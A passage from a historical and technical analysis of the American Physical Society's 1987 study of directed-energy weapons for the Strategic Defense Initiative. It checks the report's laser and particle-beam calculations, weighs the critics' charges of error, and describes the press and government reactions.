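where the steradian is the unit of solid angle. To get the intensity at the target, divide the brightness by the square of the distance. At 2,000 km, the result is about 5 kilowatts per square centimetre. At 1,000 km it is four times as much, a little over 20 kilowatts.

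The laser would therefore take about two seconds to destroy Carter's hardened missile from 2,000 km, and about half a second from 1,000 km. With Yariv's figure, it would take closer to six seconds from 2,000 km and 1.5 seconds from 1,000 km.

Even at two seconds per missile, one laser would be too slow to stop 1,400 missiles. Carter assumed that a laser would have about 150 seconds in which to fire and would spend 1.7 seconds on each missile, so it could destroy about 90. The defence would need 15 such lasers within range. But satellites keep moving, and at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. Carter's design therefore required about eleven lasers in orbit for each one in range, a proportion known as the absentee ratio, which brought the total to 160 satellites.

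A real laser would do worse than this ideal one. The mirror must hold its shape to within a fraction of a wavelength while the beam heats it, the chemical reaction shakes it and motors swing it towards the next target. If the beam is twice as wide as the ideal, the intensity falls to a quarter. If the beam wobbles by 0.27 millionths of a radian, the spot moves by its own width. The calculation also leaves out light lost at the mirrors and in the air, the time needed to turn the laser from one missile to the next, and any check that the missile has been disabled.

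The laser also needs fuel. Even on very optimistic assumptions, Carter estimated that it would need more than a kilogram of chemicals for each megajoule of light, and about 300 megajoules for each missile. To destroy 1,000 missiles, the United States would have to keep perhaps 10 million kilograms of chemicals in orbit, or about 670 space shuttle loads.

No one had a 10-metre mirror either. The panel put the state of the art for a single ground-based telescope mirror at about 8 metres, and the mirror for NASA's Space Telescope was about 2.5 metres across. A 2.5-metre mirror has a sixteenth of the area of a 10-metre one, so a laser using it would need sixteen times the power to be equally bright. This is why the panel insisted that the components had to improve together.

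### Seven candidates

The table gives the figures from the April 1987 summary. Where the panel gave a gap but no requirement, the requirement shown is the demonstrated value multiplied by the gap.

| Weapon | Required | Demonstrated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical laser (hydrogen or deuterium fluoride) | 20 MW (implied) | Over 200 kW | At least 100 times (later corrected to 20) |
| Chemical laser (atomic iodine) | 500 MW (implied) | 5 kW | At least 100,000 times |
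| Excimer laser | 100 megajoules in a pulse or train of pulses | About 10 kilojoules in a pulse | At least 10,000 times |
| Free-electron laser at about 1 micrometre | 1,000 MW on average, with peaks of 100,000 to 1 million MW | Peaks of about 1 MW | None stated; 100,000 to 1 million times in peak power |
| X-ray laser | None stated | A working device, but no proof that it could become a useful weapon | None stated |
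| Neutral particle beam | Over 100 milliamperes at a few hundred million electronvolts | The current or the energy, but not both in one machine | 100 times in voltage and in the share of time it runs |
| Electron beam | A few thousand amperes at several hundred million electronvolts, over 1,000 km | Tens of thousands of amperes at tens of millions of electronvolts; a guided beam over 95 metres | 10 times in voltage, 100 in pulse length, 1,000 in average power |

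The first row understated the power of the best chemical laser, which had exceeded 1 MW. Canavan and colleagues agreed on that figure in their exchange in Physics Today, and it makes the gap a factor of 20. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization itself reprinted the lower figure in May 1987. The correction weakens one of the panel's broadest claims, that all the candidates needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality, because this laser needed less than that in power alone. However, the panel also doubted that the record-setting design could be made much larger.

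Chemical lasers came closest to the requirement, but the panel considered excimer and free-electron lasers more attractive because their wavelengths are shorter. Brightness is inversely proportional to the square of the wavelength, so a krypton fluoride excimer laser is about 125 times as bright as a hydrogen fluoride laser of the same power with an equally perfect mirror. But engineers have to make the excimer laser's mirror and aim its beam about eleven times as precisely.

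Since those two lasers would mostly stay on the ground, relay mirrors would have to pass their beams to "fighting mirrors" in lower orbits, which would aim them at the missiles. Yariv calculated that a laser with a wavelength of one micrometre would need about 30 MW to burn through a missile's skin, but that the long route from the ground would raise this to as much as 1,000 MW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The panel's figure also assumed that a single ground laser would deal with all the targets, an assumption Canavan disputed.

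For an excimer laser that kills by impulse, the panel assumed that only a quarter of the energy would reach the target, so a 100-megajoule pulse would deliver 25 megajoules. The panel put the energy needed at about 5 kilojoules per square centimetre, so 25 megajoules would cover a spot 80 cm across. It wanted ten pulses a second so that the laser could attack many missiles, which also comes to an average of 1,000 MW. It thought that engineers might reach these levels by combining many smaller lasers, but one of the main techniques for combining them itself needed a hundredfold improvement.

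Free-electron lasers had produced peak powers of about 1,000 MW, but only at a wavelength of 8 millimetres, 8,000 times the one micrometre needed. Several ideas for reaching high power at one micrometre existed only as theory. The panel therefore asked for experiments to confirm the physics and gave no overall figure for how far the lasers fell short of what a weapon would need. It treated the X-ray laser in the same way.

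To break up a missile's structure, a neutral particle beam would have to deliver about one coulomb of charge, for instance 100 milliamperes for ten seconds. At that rate, one satellite could destroy at most 18 missiles during a three-minute boost phase, and fewer in practice, because the beam cannot reach missiles while they are still in the atmosphere. A much weaker beam might ruin a missile's electronics, but the defenders would find it harder to tell whether they had succeeded.

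Carter had chosen not to emphasise gaps of this kind, partly because of secrecy and partly because he thought a phrase like "a millionfold increase in brightness" could mislead without a deeper explanation of the technology. His main worry was that readers would equate building the right device with building a good defence. The panel's method does carry that risk, and the size of a gap is also a poor guide to how hard it is to close. Ten thousand identical modules might be easier to build than one laser that needs a new physical principle. But the method let outsiders check each requirement separately, and the panel examined more than the beams.

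### Clouds and turbulence

A laser on the ground cannot fire through thick cloud, so the panel calculated how many sites the United States would need for at least one to be clear. Five would give 99.7% availability and seven would give 99.97%.

If each site is cloudy for a fraction *p* of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* sites are cloudy at once is *pⁿ*. This chance is 0.3% for five sites and 0.03% for seven. The fifth root of 0.003 and the seventh root of 0.0003 are both about 0.31, so both figures assume that each site is cloudy about 31% of the time.

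The result depends heavily on the sites having independent weather, so the panel wanted them farther apart than a typical weather pattern extends. If two of the five sites always had the same weather, they would count as one, and the laser would be unavailable about 0.9% of the time instead of 0.3%. Timing also matters, because even 0.3% of a year is about 26 hours, and an attacker with weather satellites might be able to wait for one of them, although a government in a crisis may have little choice about when to act.

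Bloembergen and Patel later wrote that the United States would have to build five to seven lasers for each one in the battle. That ratio is right if the battle needs only one laser, but too pessimistic if it needs several, because a spare site can replace any site that is clouded over. Carter's ground-based design had twelve sites and needed four clear at once. If each is cloudy 31% of the time, at least four of the twelve would be clear 99.8% of the time, so three lasers for each one in use would be enough. The panel also wanted several large telescopes a few kilometres apart at each site, to get around local cloud.

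Even in clear air, turbulence bends different parts of a beam by different amounts, and Yariv explained that the beam might spread thousands of times as widely as it should. The proposed remedy was adaptive optics. A small laser near the relay mirror shines down through the air, and a sensor on the ground measures how the turbulence has distorted its light. Small pistons called actuators then push the surface of a flexible mirror into a shape that gives the outgoing beam the opposite distortion, so the air straightens it out. The system has to repeat this about a thousand times a second because each pattern of turbulence lasts only a few milliseconds.

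Experiments on Mount Haleakala in Hawaii had shown that the technique worked, but only with fewer than 100 actuators, a weak beam and moderate turbulence. A weapon would need more than 10,000 actuators for each telescope. Its beam would also heat the air along its path, which would spread the beam further, an effect called thermal blooming. The panel warned that at high power the distortion might become impossible to correct. Adding actuators would not help with that, so the gap between the experiments and a weapon involved unresolved physics as well as scale.

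### Finding the right target

A missile's exhaust plume is easy to see from space, but it is much brighter than the missile and far larger than the laser's spot. The missile's position within the plume depends on its altitude, motor and fuel, and the Soviet Union could change some of these unpredictably. The defence would have to aim the beam to within a millionth of a radian, or 2 metres at 2,000 km. The panel concluded that heat sensors would not be enough and that the defence would probably also need microwave radar or laser radar, which illuminates the missile with a laser and detects the reflection. If engineers could not build a laser radar that switched quickly between targets, and microwave radars needed too much power, the defence might need hundreds to thousands of sensor satellites.

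Once a missile has released its warheads, the defense must tell them apart from decoys. A warhead and a balloon decoy can look alike to heat sensors and radar, which mostly detect surfaces. Scientists hoped to distinguish them by hitting each object with a beam. A laser pulse would push a light balloon more than a heavy warhead, and a particle beam would make a solid warhead give off more radiation than a balloon. In 1987 this idea was at the conceptual and early experimental stage.

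The panel thought even a working particle beam might have to test more than ten objects a second. At ten a second, one beam would need 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, to test 100,000 objects, but Yariv put the midcourse phase at only 20 to 22 minutes. About eight satellites would therefore have to be in range and working continuously, and the defence would need more in total because others would be out of range elsewhere in their orbits. The panel expected a defence with more objects than it could track to fail suddenly, rather than let through a few more warheads for each extra decoy.

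### Power and survival in space

The satellites would need electricity all the time to control their position, cool their mirrors and run their radars. The panel estimated that each satellite would need 100 to 700 kilowatts for this and concluded that each would need a nuclear reactor, which would put perhaps a hundred or more reactors in orbit. In battle, an electrically driven weapon such as a particle accelerator would need far more power. The April summary gave a figure of 1,000 megawatts, in a passage that the panel later reworded. If chemical fuel supplied that power, each satellite would burn more than five tonnes a minute.

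All this equipment would be exposed to attack. Satellites follow predictable orbits for years, while a missile's boost phase lasts a few minutes. Mirrors and sensors are also more fragile than missiles. A Soviet laser too weak to shoot down missiles might still blind the defensive satellites. Yariv guessed that destroying the satellites would be at least a thousand times easier than using them to destroy missiles.

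The danger would be greatest during construction, when there would be too few satellites to protect one another. The panel described survivability as "highly questionable at present". Ground lasers would not be much safer, because there would be only a few large sites, which cruise missiles or saboteurs could attack without facing a defence designed to stop ballistic missiles.

The Soviet Union could also change its missiles, which the panel thought might be cheaper and easier than improving the defence. In Carter's Office of Technology Assessment calculation, 160 satellites were enough to counter 1,400 missiles resembling the American MX. If the Soviets covered the missiles with heat shielding and spun them in flight, so that the beam could not stay on one spot, the number of satellites needed rose to 960. If the missiles finished their boost phase early, it rose to between 800 and 1,600.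 Lasers a hundred times brighter would reduce it to 20 or 30 against the original missiles. The panel expected a system designed for the missiles of 1987 to be inadequate by the time anyone deployed it.

### From gaps to dates

The size of a gap does not directly show how many years it would take to close. Richard Zare, a chemist on the panel, compared the task to scaling up a car by a factor of a thousand. It isn't clear whether the weight, the volume or the speed should grow, and the designer may have to rethink the whole car. In the opening chapter, the panel argued that improvements of several orders of magnitude usually depend on new discoveries and inventions, which nobody can schedule.

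The panel based its dates on past experience with very large systems. Engineers typically stop changing the technology several years before deployment, and the basic science has to be in place more than a decade before. By this rule of thumb, a system deployed in 2000 would have to use science settled before 1990. In 1987, experiments had not yet confirmed some of the basic ideas behind the free-electron and X-ray lasers, so 2000 was, if anything, optimistic. But the rule is much less reliable than the calculations of power and brightness.

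The same reasoning led the panel close to advising on how to run the programme. It warned against pushing immature technology into full-scale engineering tests, because designers would have to commit to inadequate components and the tests would use up money that could have gone to research on better ideas.

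## Which of the critics' charges were right?

The most detailed criticism came from Wood and Canavan, the physicists from Livermore and Los Alamos. On 19 May 1987, less than four weeks after the study appeared, they told Republican members of the House that it contained errors by factors of 10 to 100 "on vital matters". The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization reprinted their statement. Canavan had written a paper of about 70 pages with the supporting calculations. The panel answered in June, and in November Physics Today printed Canavan's arguments on ten issues side by side with those of the panel's chairmen, Bloembergen and Patel.

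In May, Wood and Canavan accused the panel of "sins of ignorance", but by June Canavan was telling Physics Today that "there was no cabal" and that he saw himself as a reviewer who wanted the report to be more accurate. The November debate isn't a complete test of either side's case, because the APS chose the ten issues and most of them concerned the boost phase, while Canavan thought midcourse was probably more important. Even so, the debate shows that the panel made one clear mistake, about chemical lasers, and a less clear one, about particle beams. Most of the other disputes came from different assumptions, and a few charges rested on misreadings.

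### The chemical laser

The panel's clear mistake was understating the chemical laser's power. The first numbered conclusion of the April summary gave it as 200 kilowatts, while chapter 3 gave more than 1 megawatt. This made the gap in power a factor of 100 instead of about 20. In its June response, the panel conceded that "Wood and Canavan are correct."

SDIO had altered the figure during the security review. It later allowed the true one back because, according to Physics Today, Aviation Week had since printed it. The panel corrected chapter 3 but forgot the summary, an oversight that one member called "an editorial boo-boo". Wood and Canavan hinted that the error was deliberate, asking why the wrong number was in the part that most reporters would read. The history doesn't support them. The low figure came from SDIO's side, and anyone trying to mislead readers would hardly have put the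 right one in chapter 3. But SDIO said that it had commented only on classification and that editing was the society's job, which is a fair defence where the uncorrected summary is concerned.

Bloembergen and Patel argued that the correction made little practical difference. The record-setting design could not grow much further, so engineers would need a different one that nobody had yet demonstrated. The panel had warned about scaling in April, directly beneath the wrong figure, so this was not an excuse invented afterwards.

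Wood and Canavan wanted to shrink the gap further, to a factor of three. They had in mind a 5 MW laser with a 4-metre mirror, which would be one twenty-fifth as bright as the 20 MW laser with a 10-metre mirror at the same wavelength. At 1,000 km it would deliver about 0.9 kilowatts per square centimetre. If Carter's rough figure of 1 kilojoule per square centimetre for existing liquid-fuelled Soviet missiles was right, the laser could destroy one of them in a little over a second. A missile hardened to 10 kilojoules per square centimetre would take about 12 seconds.

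The factor of three is therefore defensible for the missiles of 1987, but not for those the panel expected a defence to face. Bloembergen and Patel replied that their conclusion was about realistic future threats, and that the critics had also assumed short ranges, quick changes of target and a nearly perfect beam. But the panel had written in April that "even the least demanding strategic defense applications" needed the hundredfold increase. A partial defence against existing missiles is surely less demanding than a shield against future ones, so the panel had claimed too much even apart from the wrong number.

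### From "two or more" to "one or more"

The mistake also undermined the panel's broader claim that every candidate needed improvements of "two or more orders of magnitude" in power and beam quality. The society's press release had stated the required improvement in capital letters as a factor of at least 100.

The panel revised the text for Reviews of Modern Physics, which published it in July. In the exchange between Canavan and colleagues, the chairmen described the revisions as the correction of one clerical error and "minor rewording in a few places". But the revisions very probably softened the general finding. Both the copy that SDIO reprinted in May 1987 and the extract in The Scientist have "two or more orders of magnitude", while Physics Today's *May the force be with you!* (2011) quotes "one or more orders of magnitude" without identifying the version it quotes.

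If it does, "minor" is hard to defend, though the chairmen could reasonably have called the change a consequence of the clerical correction. The sentence covered every candidate weapon, and the panel had weakened it tenfold. That also weakened the next sentence, on the need for "similar improvements" in supporting technologies such as tracking and space power. The evidence on the other lasers had not changed. By the panel's figures, excimer lasers still fell short by a factor of 10,000 and iodine lasers by 100,000. The panel could have informed readers better by keeping the hundredfold claim and making an exception for one kind of chemical laser. People who remembered the capital letters in the press release deserved to hear that the claim had changed.

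The panel also reworded its conclusion about electrical power in battle. In April it had estimated that weapons such as particle accelerators would need 1,000 MW. Wood and Canavan multiplied a current of 0.1 amperes by 100 million volts to get a beam of 10 MW. At three watts of electricity for each watt of beam, they estimated that the weapon would need 30 MW. The panel then explained that the 1,000 MW figure was for lasers, and put the requirement for a neutral particle beam at 200 MW, within a range of 100 to 1,000 MW. When Canavan used the panel's preferred 250 million volts, his estimate rose to about 80 MW.

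Both sides had revised their estimates, reducing the disagreement from a factor of 33 to a factor of 2.5. Bloembergen and Patel said they had reworded the passage to avoid confusion. But it is fairer to call the April figure an error, because it was five times the panel's own later estimate.

### One equation, two spots

The largest error that Wood and Canavan alleged in their May statement concerned the excimer laser, which destroys a missile with a violent pulse. Wood and Canavan said that the report's own formulas gave a requirement of 6 MW, not 1,000 MW, a discrepancy of a factor of 160. Yet both sides were using the same equation:

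energy at the laser = loss factor × energy per square centimetre × π × (spot radius)²

| | Canavan | The panel |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per square centimetre | 5 kilojoules | 5 kilojoules |
| Spot radius | 10 cm | About 40 cm (implied) |
| Spot area | 314 cm² | About 5,000 cm² |
| Energy on the target | 1.6 megajoules | 25 megajoules |
| Loss factor | 4 | 4 |
| Energy at the laser | 6 megajoules | 100 megajoules |

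The panel's spot is four times as wide, so it needs sixteen times the energy. The remaining factor of ten comes from the number of lasers. Canavan had ten lasers, each firing once a second, while the panel had one laser firing ten times a second. Canavan's total for all ten lasers was 60 MW, about a sixteenth of the panel's.

He took the 10 cm radius from the report, where it is the smallest for which a simplified calculation holds. That calculation assumes that the hot gas pushes straight out from the surface and little of it escapes sideways. Bloembergen and Patel replied that the figure was a guide to the spot size needed in laboratory tests, not to how small a spot a weapon could make on a distant missile. They expected spots of 30 cm to 1 metre, because the light would have to pass up through the atmosphere and travel a long way between relay mirrors.

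The spot size Canavan assumed was physically possible. Krypton fluoride light from a perfect 2.5-metre mirror would spread to about 20 cm across at 2,000 km, which is what he needed. But that figure leaves no allowance for turbulence, mirror imperfections or beam jitter, and the experiments on Haleakala had corrected only a weak beam. The panel's assumption was much more realistic for 1987.

The panel's figure of 100 megajoules, though, was a reasonable middle estimate rather than the least that such a laser would need. Bloembergen and Patel called 25 megajoules a minimum. If their 30 cm was a radius, the equation gives 14 megajoules on the target and 57 at the laser. If it was a diameter, the figures are 3.5 and 14.

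The chairmen had also changed their defence. In June Patel told Physics Today that the disputed section was about X-rays and that the panel should have said so in its heading. "Canavan caught us out here," he admitted. Canavan had a good answer to the X-ray explanation, because the calculation was about excimer lasers and came from a briefing he himself had given the panel in August 1985. By November the chairmen had dropped that explanation and were relying on the spot size.

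The panel had evidently been thinking of large spots before anyone criticised it, although a shifting defence usually deserves suspicion. The April summary already mentioned a spot of about one square metre, which would take 50 megajoules, for beams fired down through the atmosphere. The panel's mistake was failing to state the spot size next to the 100-megajoule requirement, where a reader could have checked it.

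Bloembergen and Patel also made a weaker argument, that SDIO itself had demoted excimer lasers to a backup. Canavan replied that "physics determines what is right; budgets, only what is popular." He was right, but even his own figure of 6 megajoules was about 600 times what the best excimer laser had produced in a pulse, which was about 10 kilojoules.

### How far, and how many?

A laser has to be four times as powerful to do the same damage from twice the distance. The panel had assumed a range of about 2,000 km for lasers in orbit. Canavan argued that a satellite over the launch area would only have to deal with missiles inside a zone of radius

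R = 2 × (Earth's radius) ÷ √(z × N)

where N is the number of satellites and z, about 3, allows for orbits that concentrate them where the missiles are. For 100 satellites this gives 740 km, or about 520 km when averaged over the zone. If the satellites orbit at 500 km, the average distance to a target is about 720 km.

Bloembergen and Patel objected that low satellites would be too easy to attack. They considered 500 km the lowest plausible altitude, with ranges of about 1,000 km, and said that most of their briefers had proposed orbits at about 1,000 km. But these altitudes alone don't imply a range of 2,000 km. By Canavan's formula, 100 satellites at 1,000 km would be about 1,130 km from their targets on average, and would need only a third of the power required at 2,000 km. Canavan acknowledged that the formula is a simplification, but his argument was the stronger one, because Bloembergen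 and Patel didn't explain what was wrong with it.

He also thought smaller lasers might be cheaper overall. He estimated that lasers a quarter as bright would require twice as many satellites, so the whole fleet would weigh half as much if each satellite's mass was proportional to its laser's brightness. The chairmen answered that a swarm of weak lasers in low orbits would make the survival problem as bad as possible. Choosing between these designs would require knowing how many satellites would survive an attack, which wasn't among the ten issues.

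The argument about free-electron lasers was partly a confusion between two machines. Wood and Canavan described a 4 MW visible-light laser in orbit with a 4-metre mirror. They were right that it would be about as bright as the 20 MW chemical laser, and at 40% efficiency it would use 10 MW of electricity. They contrasted this with the report's figure of 1,000 MW, but that was the light output of a single laser on the ground, whose beam would have to travel much farther by way of relay mirrors.

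Bloembergen and Patel showed that the figures were consistent. Canavan's paper had suggested 50 or more small lasers on the ground. Fifty 4 MW lasers would produce 200 MW in total, and the longer path would spread the beam enough to require at least five times as much power, or at least 1,000 MW.

Dividing the work among many lasers doesn't reduce that total much, but building fifty 20 MW lasers is a very different engineering job from building one of 1,000 MW. The panel wrote as if any ground-based free-electron laser would need 1,000 MW, when that figure depended on a particular design. According to Canavan, SDIO agreed at a House hearing in September 1987 that there was no basis for assuming one laser had to engage every missile. The panel did have reasons for its choice, since every small laser would need its own relay mirror and spare sites for cloudy weather, and SDIO's planners had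 already rejected using many small lasers. But it should have said that the 1,000 MW figure came from the design it chose.

### Shielded missiles and hungry satellites

Wood and Canavan rightly objected to how the panel calculated the number of warheads a Soviet SS-18 would lose to shielding. In its example, the panel divided six tonnes of shielding among the stages in proportion to their mass, which put most of it on the heavy first stage, and found that the missile could still carry five of its ten warheads. But shielding covers a surface, so for an even coat it should be divided in proportion to the stages' surface area. Canavan calculated that with six tonnes spread evenly, the missile could carry only three to five warheads.

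The panel accepted Canavan's calculation but not the six-tonne coat. Spread evenly, that mass would be about 2 grams per square centimetre, while the panel's laser requirements assumed a coat half as heavy. Three tonnes would therefore be enough, and the missile could keep six or seven warheads. After Canavan's correction to the method and the panel's correction to the mass, the result was worse for the defence than in the original example.

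The critics had less success against the panel's proposal that missiles could spin to spread a laser's heat around their skin. Wood and Canavan called this the kind of idea a bright undergraduate might have. The outward force on a missile's walls grows with the square of the spin rate. For a rocket 3 metres across, one turn a second gives about six times the force of gravity, and ten turns a second gives about 600 times. Bloembergen and Patel complained that the critics' objections applied to ten turns a second, when the panel had proposed one. But in their May statement Wood and Canavan had also argued that one turn a second would require stronger tanks, and that the Soviets could not modify missiles already in their silos. The panel replied that this depended on details of the design, which neither side had.

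Another charge was no longer in dispute by November. In May, Wood and Canavan said that the panel had misunderstood missiles that finish their boost very early. The bus must still coast to an altitude of about 150 km before it releases its warheads, because lower down even the thin air would expose the decoys. This would leave about 12 seconds for a particle beam to attack a fully loaded bus. In the debate, Canavan said that his paper had not accused the panel of inconsistency on this point and that there was no significant disagreement.

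The panel and its critics disagreed about the satellites' everyday power needs partly because they expected the satellites to carry different equipment. The panel estimated 100 to 700 kilowatts. Wood and Canavan said that a few kilowatts was typical and that none of SDIO's main designs included a radar. But the panel had allowed for other equipment because it had concluded that heat sensors would not be enough to aim the beams. SDIO's own estimate was about 50 kilowatts, half the panel's lowest figure but at least ten times what the critics considered typical.

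Bloembergen and Patel argued that even tens of kilowatts would require a nuclear reactor, because large solar arrays are easy targets and radiation damages them over ten years. They may have been right. But in April the panel had said reactors were needed because of the amount of power required, so it was now giving a different reason for the same conclusion.

### A telescope and a factor of a million

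The most spectacular charge, that the panel's calculations were off by a factor of as much as 2²⁰, or about a million, was the least deserved. It came from a letter by Russell Seitz (not Frederick Seitz, the former APS president who supported SDI) that the Wall Street Journal published in July 1987.

The letter started from a remark about the Hubble Space Telescope. The panel had written that the total system cost of the telescope's 2.4-metre main mirror was about $1.2 billion, and Russell Seitz took this as the price of the mirror. The wording was clumsy and easy to misread, but both "system cost" and the article the panel cited indicated that the figure was for the whole telescope. The mirror alone had cost $5 million to make. Bloembergen and Patel said they had explained this to Seitz before he published his estimates, and the panel stated both costs in the journal version.

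Even if someone made the mistake, it would explain only a factor of 240, or about 2⁸, the ratio of $1.2 billion to $5 million. The price of the mirror cannot explain the remaining factor of roughly 4,000. More importantly, the panel had not estimated the cost of a defence, so the error could not have distorted any such estimate.

Canavan repeated the charge in his closing statement anyway, writing that even a tutorial should not contain calculations wrong by such factors. It was his weakest argument in the debate, because it had nothing to do with the physics of beam weapons. He had already caught a real mistake about chemical lasers and improved the calculation of shielding.

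### Did every error point the same way?

Frederick Seitz, in *APS Report Has Numerous Errors*, complained that the mistakes were "always in one direction", making defence look harder than it was, and accused the society of acting politically. Wood and Canavan offered a more interesting explanation. Physicists recheck results that conflict with their intuition, so if the panel's members already believed that missile defence was extremely difficult, they would have been less likely to recheck a pessimistic result.

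This plausibly explains how honest people make mistakes that favor one side, and it fits the chemical-laser error quite well. SDIO supplied the wrong figure, but the figure remained in the first numbered conclusion while the panel, the review committee and the Council all had the text. Anyone who remembered chapter 3 could have noticed the error. A figure that made the laser look five times too powerful would probably have attracted more attention.

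The pattern is weaker evidence of a general slant. The panel at least partly conceded errors or overestimates on the chemical laser, the particle beam's power and the satellites' everyday power. All three made a defence look harder, but if each had been equally likely to go either way, that would happen one time in eight. The critics were also looking for mistakes that hurt SDI and would have had little reason to report others. One mistake did go the other way, since by its own later figures the panel had exaggerated what the Soviets would give up by adding shielding. The bigger discrepancies also weren't independent, because the excimer and free-electron figures both assumed a single ground laser.

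The same test raises a problem for Wood and Canavan. They assumed small spots, short ranges, low losses and modest power needs, all of which helped the defence. They had told the House members that an effective defence was reasonably likely within a decade, so they would not have gone back to check an optimistic result.

Bloembergen and Patel, the panel's chairmen, answered that its members had agreed unanimously despite widely different political views. But unanimity does little to expose a technical assumption that everyone on the panel takes for granted. The chairmen also believed that many scientists would find their conclusions too optimistic. This point would have been more useful if they had quoted some of those scientists' calculations.

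Wood and Canavan thought that outside reviewers would have caught the errors. They complained that the Council had not sent the report to anonymous referees, and that nobody on its review committee had ever worked on military uses of directed energy. They were wrong about Townes, who had worked on laser missile defence in the early 1960s. Their better suggestion was to follow the General Accounting Office, which routinely asked the people it was reviewing to comment on a draft and printed their replies with its reports. SDIO had the panel's text for more than six months and commented only on secrecy. If the panel had asked for technical comments at the same time, it would have lost no time, and SDIO could hardly have missed a wrong figure for its own laser.

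By the critics' own account, correcting the report would not have changed it very much. Wood and Canavan, the two physicists who had attacked the calculations most fiercely, said that once the panel had fixed its mistakes, the report would contain no surprises for people working on beam weapons. They included its "decade-long developmental time scales" in this, though SDIO did dispute the panel's timing.

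### The quarrel over space in the journal

Some critics also believed that the society had shut them out. Frederick Seitz told the House members that he had asked the editor of Reviews of Modern Physics about publishing a critical paper alongside the report, and had come away with the impression that timely publication was unlikely. In September the nuclear physicist Edward Teller went further, telling The Scientist that people working on SDI had submitted their arguments to appear with the report and that "they were refused." He called it a failure of free speech in science.

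Bloembergen replied in *Letters* that these people had "always been free to submit manuscripts" and that Teller had unjustifiably damaged the society's reputation. The two claims are compatible, because an editor can decline to print a critique in the same issue as a report and still be willing to send it to referees in the usual way. Seitz described a conversation and an impression, not a rejected manuscript, and Teller didn't name a paper or an author in the remark Bloembergen quoted. There was also some tension in the critics' position, since Wood and Canavan held that work without peer review was not worth reading, but a critique written in May could hardly have been thoroughly refereed in time for the July issue.

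Robert Park, the head of the APS public affairs office, defended the society in *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics*. He wrote that only Wood and Canavan had challenged the report on technical grounds, and that they had seen it before it was published. That is hard to reconcile with their own account, in which puzzling newspaper coverage prompted them to look at the report.

The critics had outlets for their views. Their analysis was in the Congressional Record by 20 May. Los Alamos released Canavan's paper that month and later issued a formal version, Canavan (1988), in *Directed Energy Concepts for Strategic Defense*. Canavan had complained that finding a proper forum was a problem, and he thanked the APS and Physics Today for giving him one in November.

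But that was almost seven months after the report came out, and it was in a magazine, not the journal that physicists would consult years later. Teller exaggerated when he talked of free speech, but the society had made itself vulnerable to the charge. It could have announced in April that the journal would print a refereed critique, with the panel's reply, as soon as one was ready.

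## How did the government, Congress and the society's own members receive it?

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), whose programme the panel had examined, reacted more mildly than many of the programme's outside supporters. It said publicly that it was pleased the APS had responded to Reagan's appeal to scientists, and it treated the study as a challenge to physicists to help solve the remaining problems. It praised the technical chapters but called the conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic" about its chances of having the technology ready for a decision on full-scale development in the 1990s.

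The two sides may have been closer on timing than this suggests. Ten years from publication was 1997, still in the 1990s, although the panel had written "a decade or more" and the official plan was to decide early in the 1990s. On 22 May SDIO's directed-energy office made the better objection that the panel had given no analysis to justify any particular timetable. This was largely true, since the panel had relied on a rule of thumb about how long very large systems take. But SDIO would show its own timetable only to people with security clearances, so the public could not compare the two.

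SDIO also said the panel had identified basically no new issues. It planned to measure its progress against the report and thought the report might attract technical talent. SDIO needed physicists, which may help explain why it didn't challenge their society more strongly.

### Had research overtaken the report?

SDIO also objected that the report was a "snapshot" and that researchers had made significant progress since the panel prepared it. SDIO gave public examples of this progress for two of the weapons.

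The panel had written that making a free-electron laser work at short wavelengths and high power was harder than just raising its average power. SDIO answered that researchers had since run such a laser in visible light, cut the wavelength by a factor of 800 and made the source of the electron beam a hundred times as bright. But it gave no power for any of these lasers, and the panel's point was about combining short wavelengths with high power. The panel had already credited free-electron lasers with 1 MW at one micrometre, a wavelength only slightly longer than that of visible light. SDIO also didn't say what wavelength the factor of 800 started from. If it was the 8 millimetres of the panel's most powerful example, the new wavelength was 10 micrometres, ten times as long as the panel thought a weapon needed.

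SDIO had a better answer on the neutral particle beam. The panel had noted that nobody had reported continuously running the newest ion sources, which feed the accelerator. SDIO now had a continuous source that produced 50% more current than a weapon required and met its goals for beam quality. Researchers at Los Alamos had also accelerated the full current to 5 million electronvolts without significantly degrading the beam.

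SDIO called the remaining step to higher energies "a modest extrapolation". But the panel's preferred energy was 250 million electronvolts, 50 times what the Los Alamos machine had reached, so the voltage gap was still close to the factor of 100 in the report. Research accelerators already reached several hundred million electronvolts, but with about a hundredth of the current. SDIO had removed one obstacle on the panel's list but still faced the main one, getting the current and the energy from the same machine.

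The snapshot objection was fair in principle, because any review of an active research programme starts to age once its data collection ends. It was awkward for SDIO to raise, though, because the government's own security review took up more than six of the seven months between the panel's submission and publication, by Physics Today's dates. SDIO's public examples also all concerned producing beams, and none dealt with whether the satellites could survive an attack, even though better lasers would also be better weapons against satellites.

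### Doubtful or feasible?

The panel found that there was too little information to decide whether the weapons could work, which newspaper headlines shortened to "doubt". The New York Times ran the story on its front page under "Physicists Express 'Star Wars' Doubt; Long Delays Seen". "Doubt" can mean disbelief, but the panel had expressed only uncertainty. The Los Angeles Times story, *Physicists Cast Doubt on Feasibility of 'Star Wars'*, went further, with "strong doubt" in its opening sentence. It also reported that the panel questioned whether the huge cost would be worthwhile, though the panel had drawn no conclusion about cost. The society's press release may have encouraged this reading, because it raised the subject of cost before explaining that the panel had left the question open.

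A summary in New Zealand's Press erred in the other direction. It reported that the panel thought a decade would pass before it was clear that the defence "can work", but the panel had declined to say whether it could. The headline of Science News' *APS on SDI* (1987), "Too Soon to Decide", was closer to the panel's finding.

The Los Angeles Times editorial *Right the First Time* summarized the finding as "Not now, not soon, maybe never", which is blunt but defensible. It also recalled Reagan's warning in his 1983 speech that the task might not be finished before the end of the century and would probably take decades. The panel's timetable was therefore compatible with the president's original one, though much harder to reconcile with the hopes of people who by 1987 wanted to start deployment within a few years.

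Petras Avizonis, the panel member from the Air Force laboratory, gave the most optimistic reading of anyone who had worked on the report. The Albuquerque Tribune interviewed him under the headline "Physicist confident of SDI technology", and its reporter wrote that, according to Avizonis, the study showed the programme was feasible. He was more careful in the words she quoted, saying that no basic science ruled the weapons out, but also that "we should do it if it is effective" and that nobody would know whether it could be effective until researchers had done a lot more work. The interview was the only newspaper article in the dossier SDIO compiled on the report.

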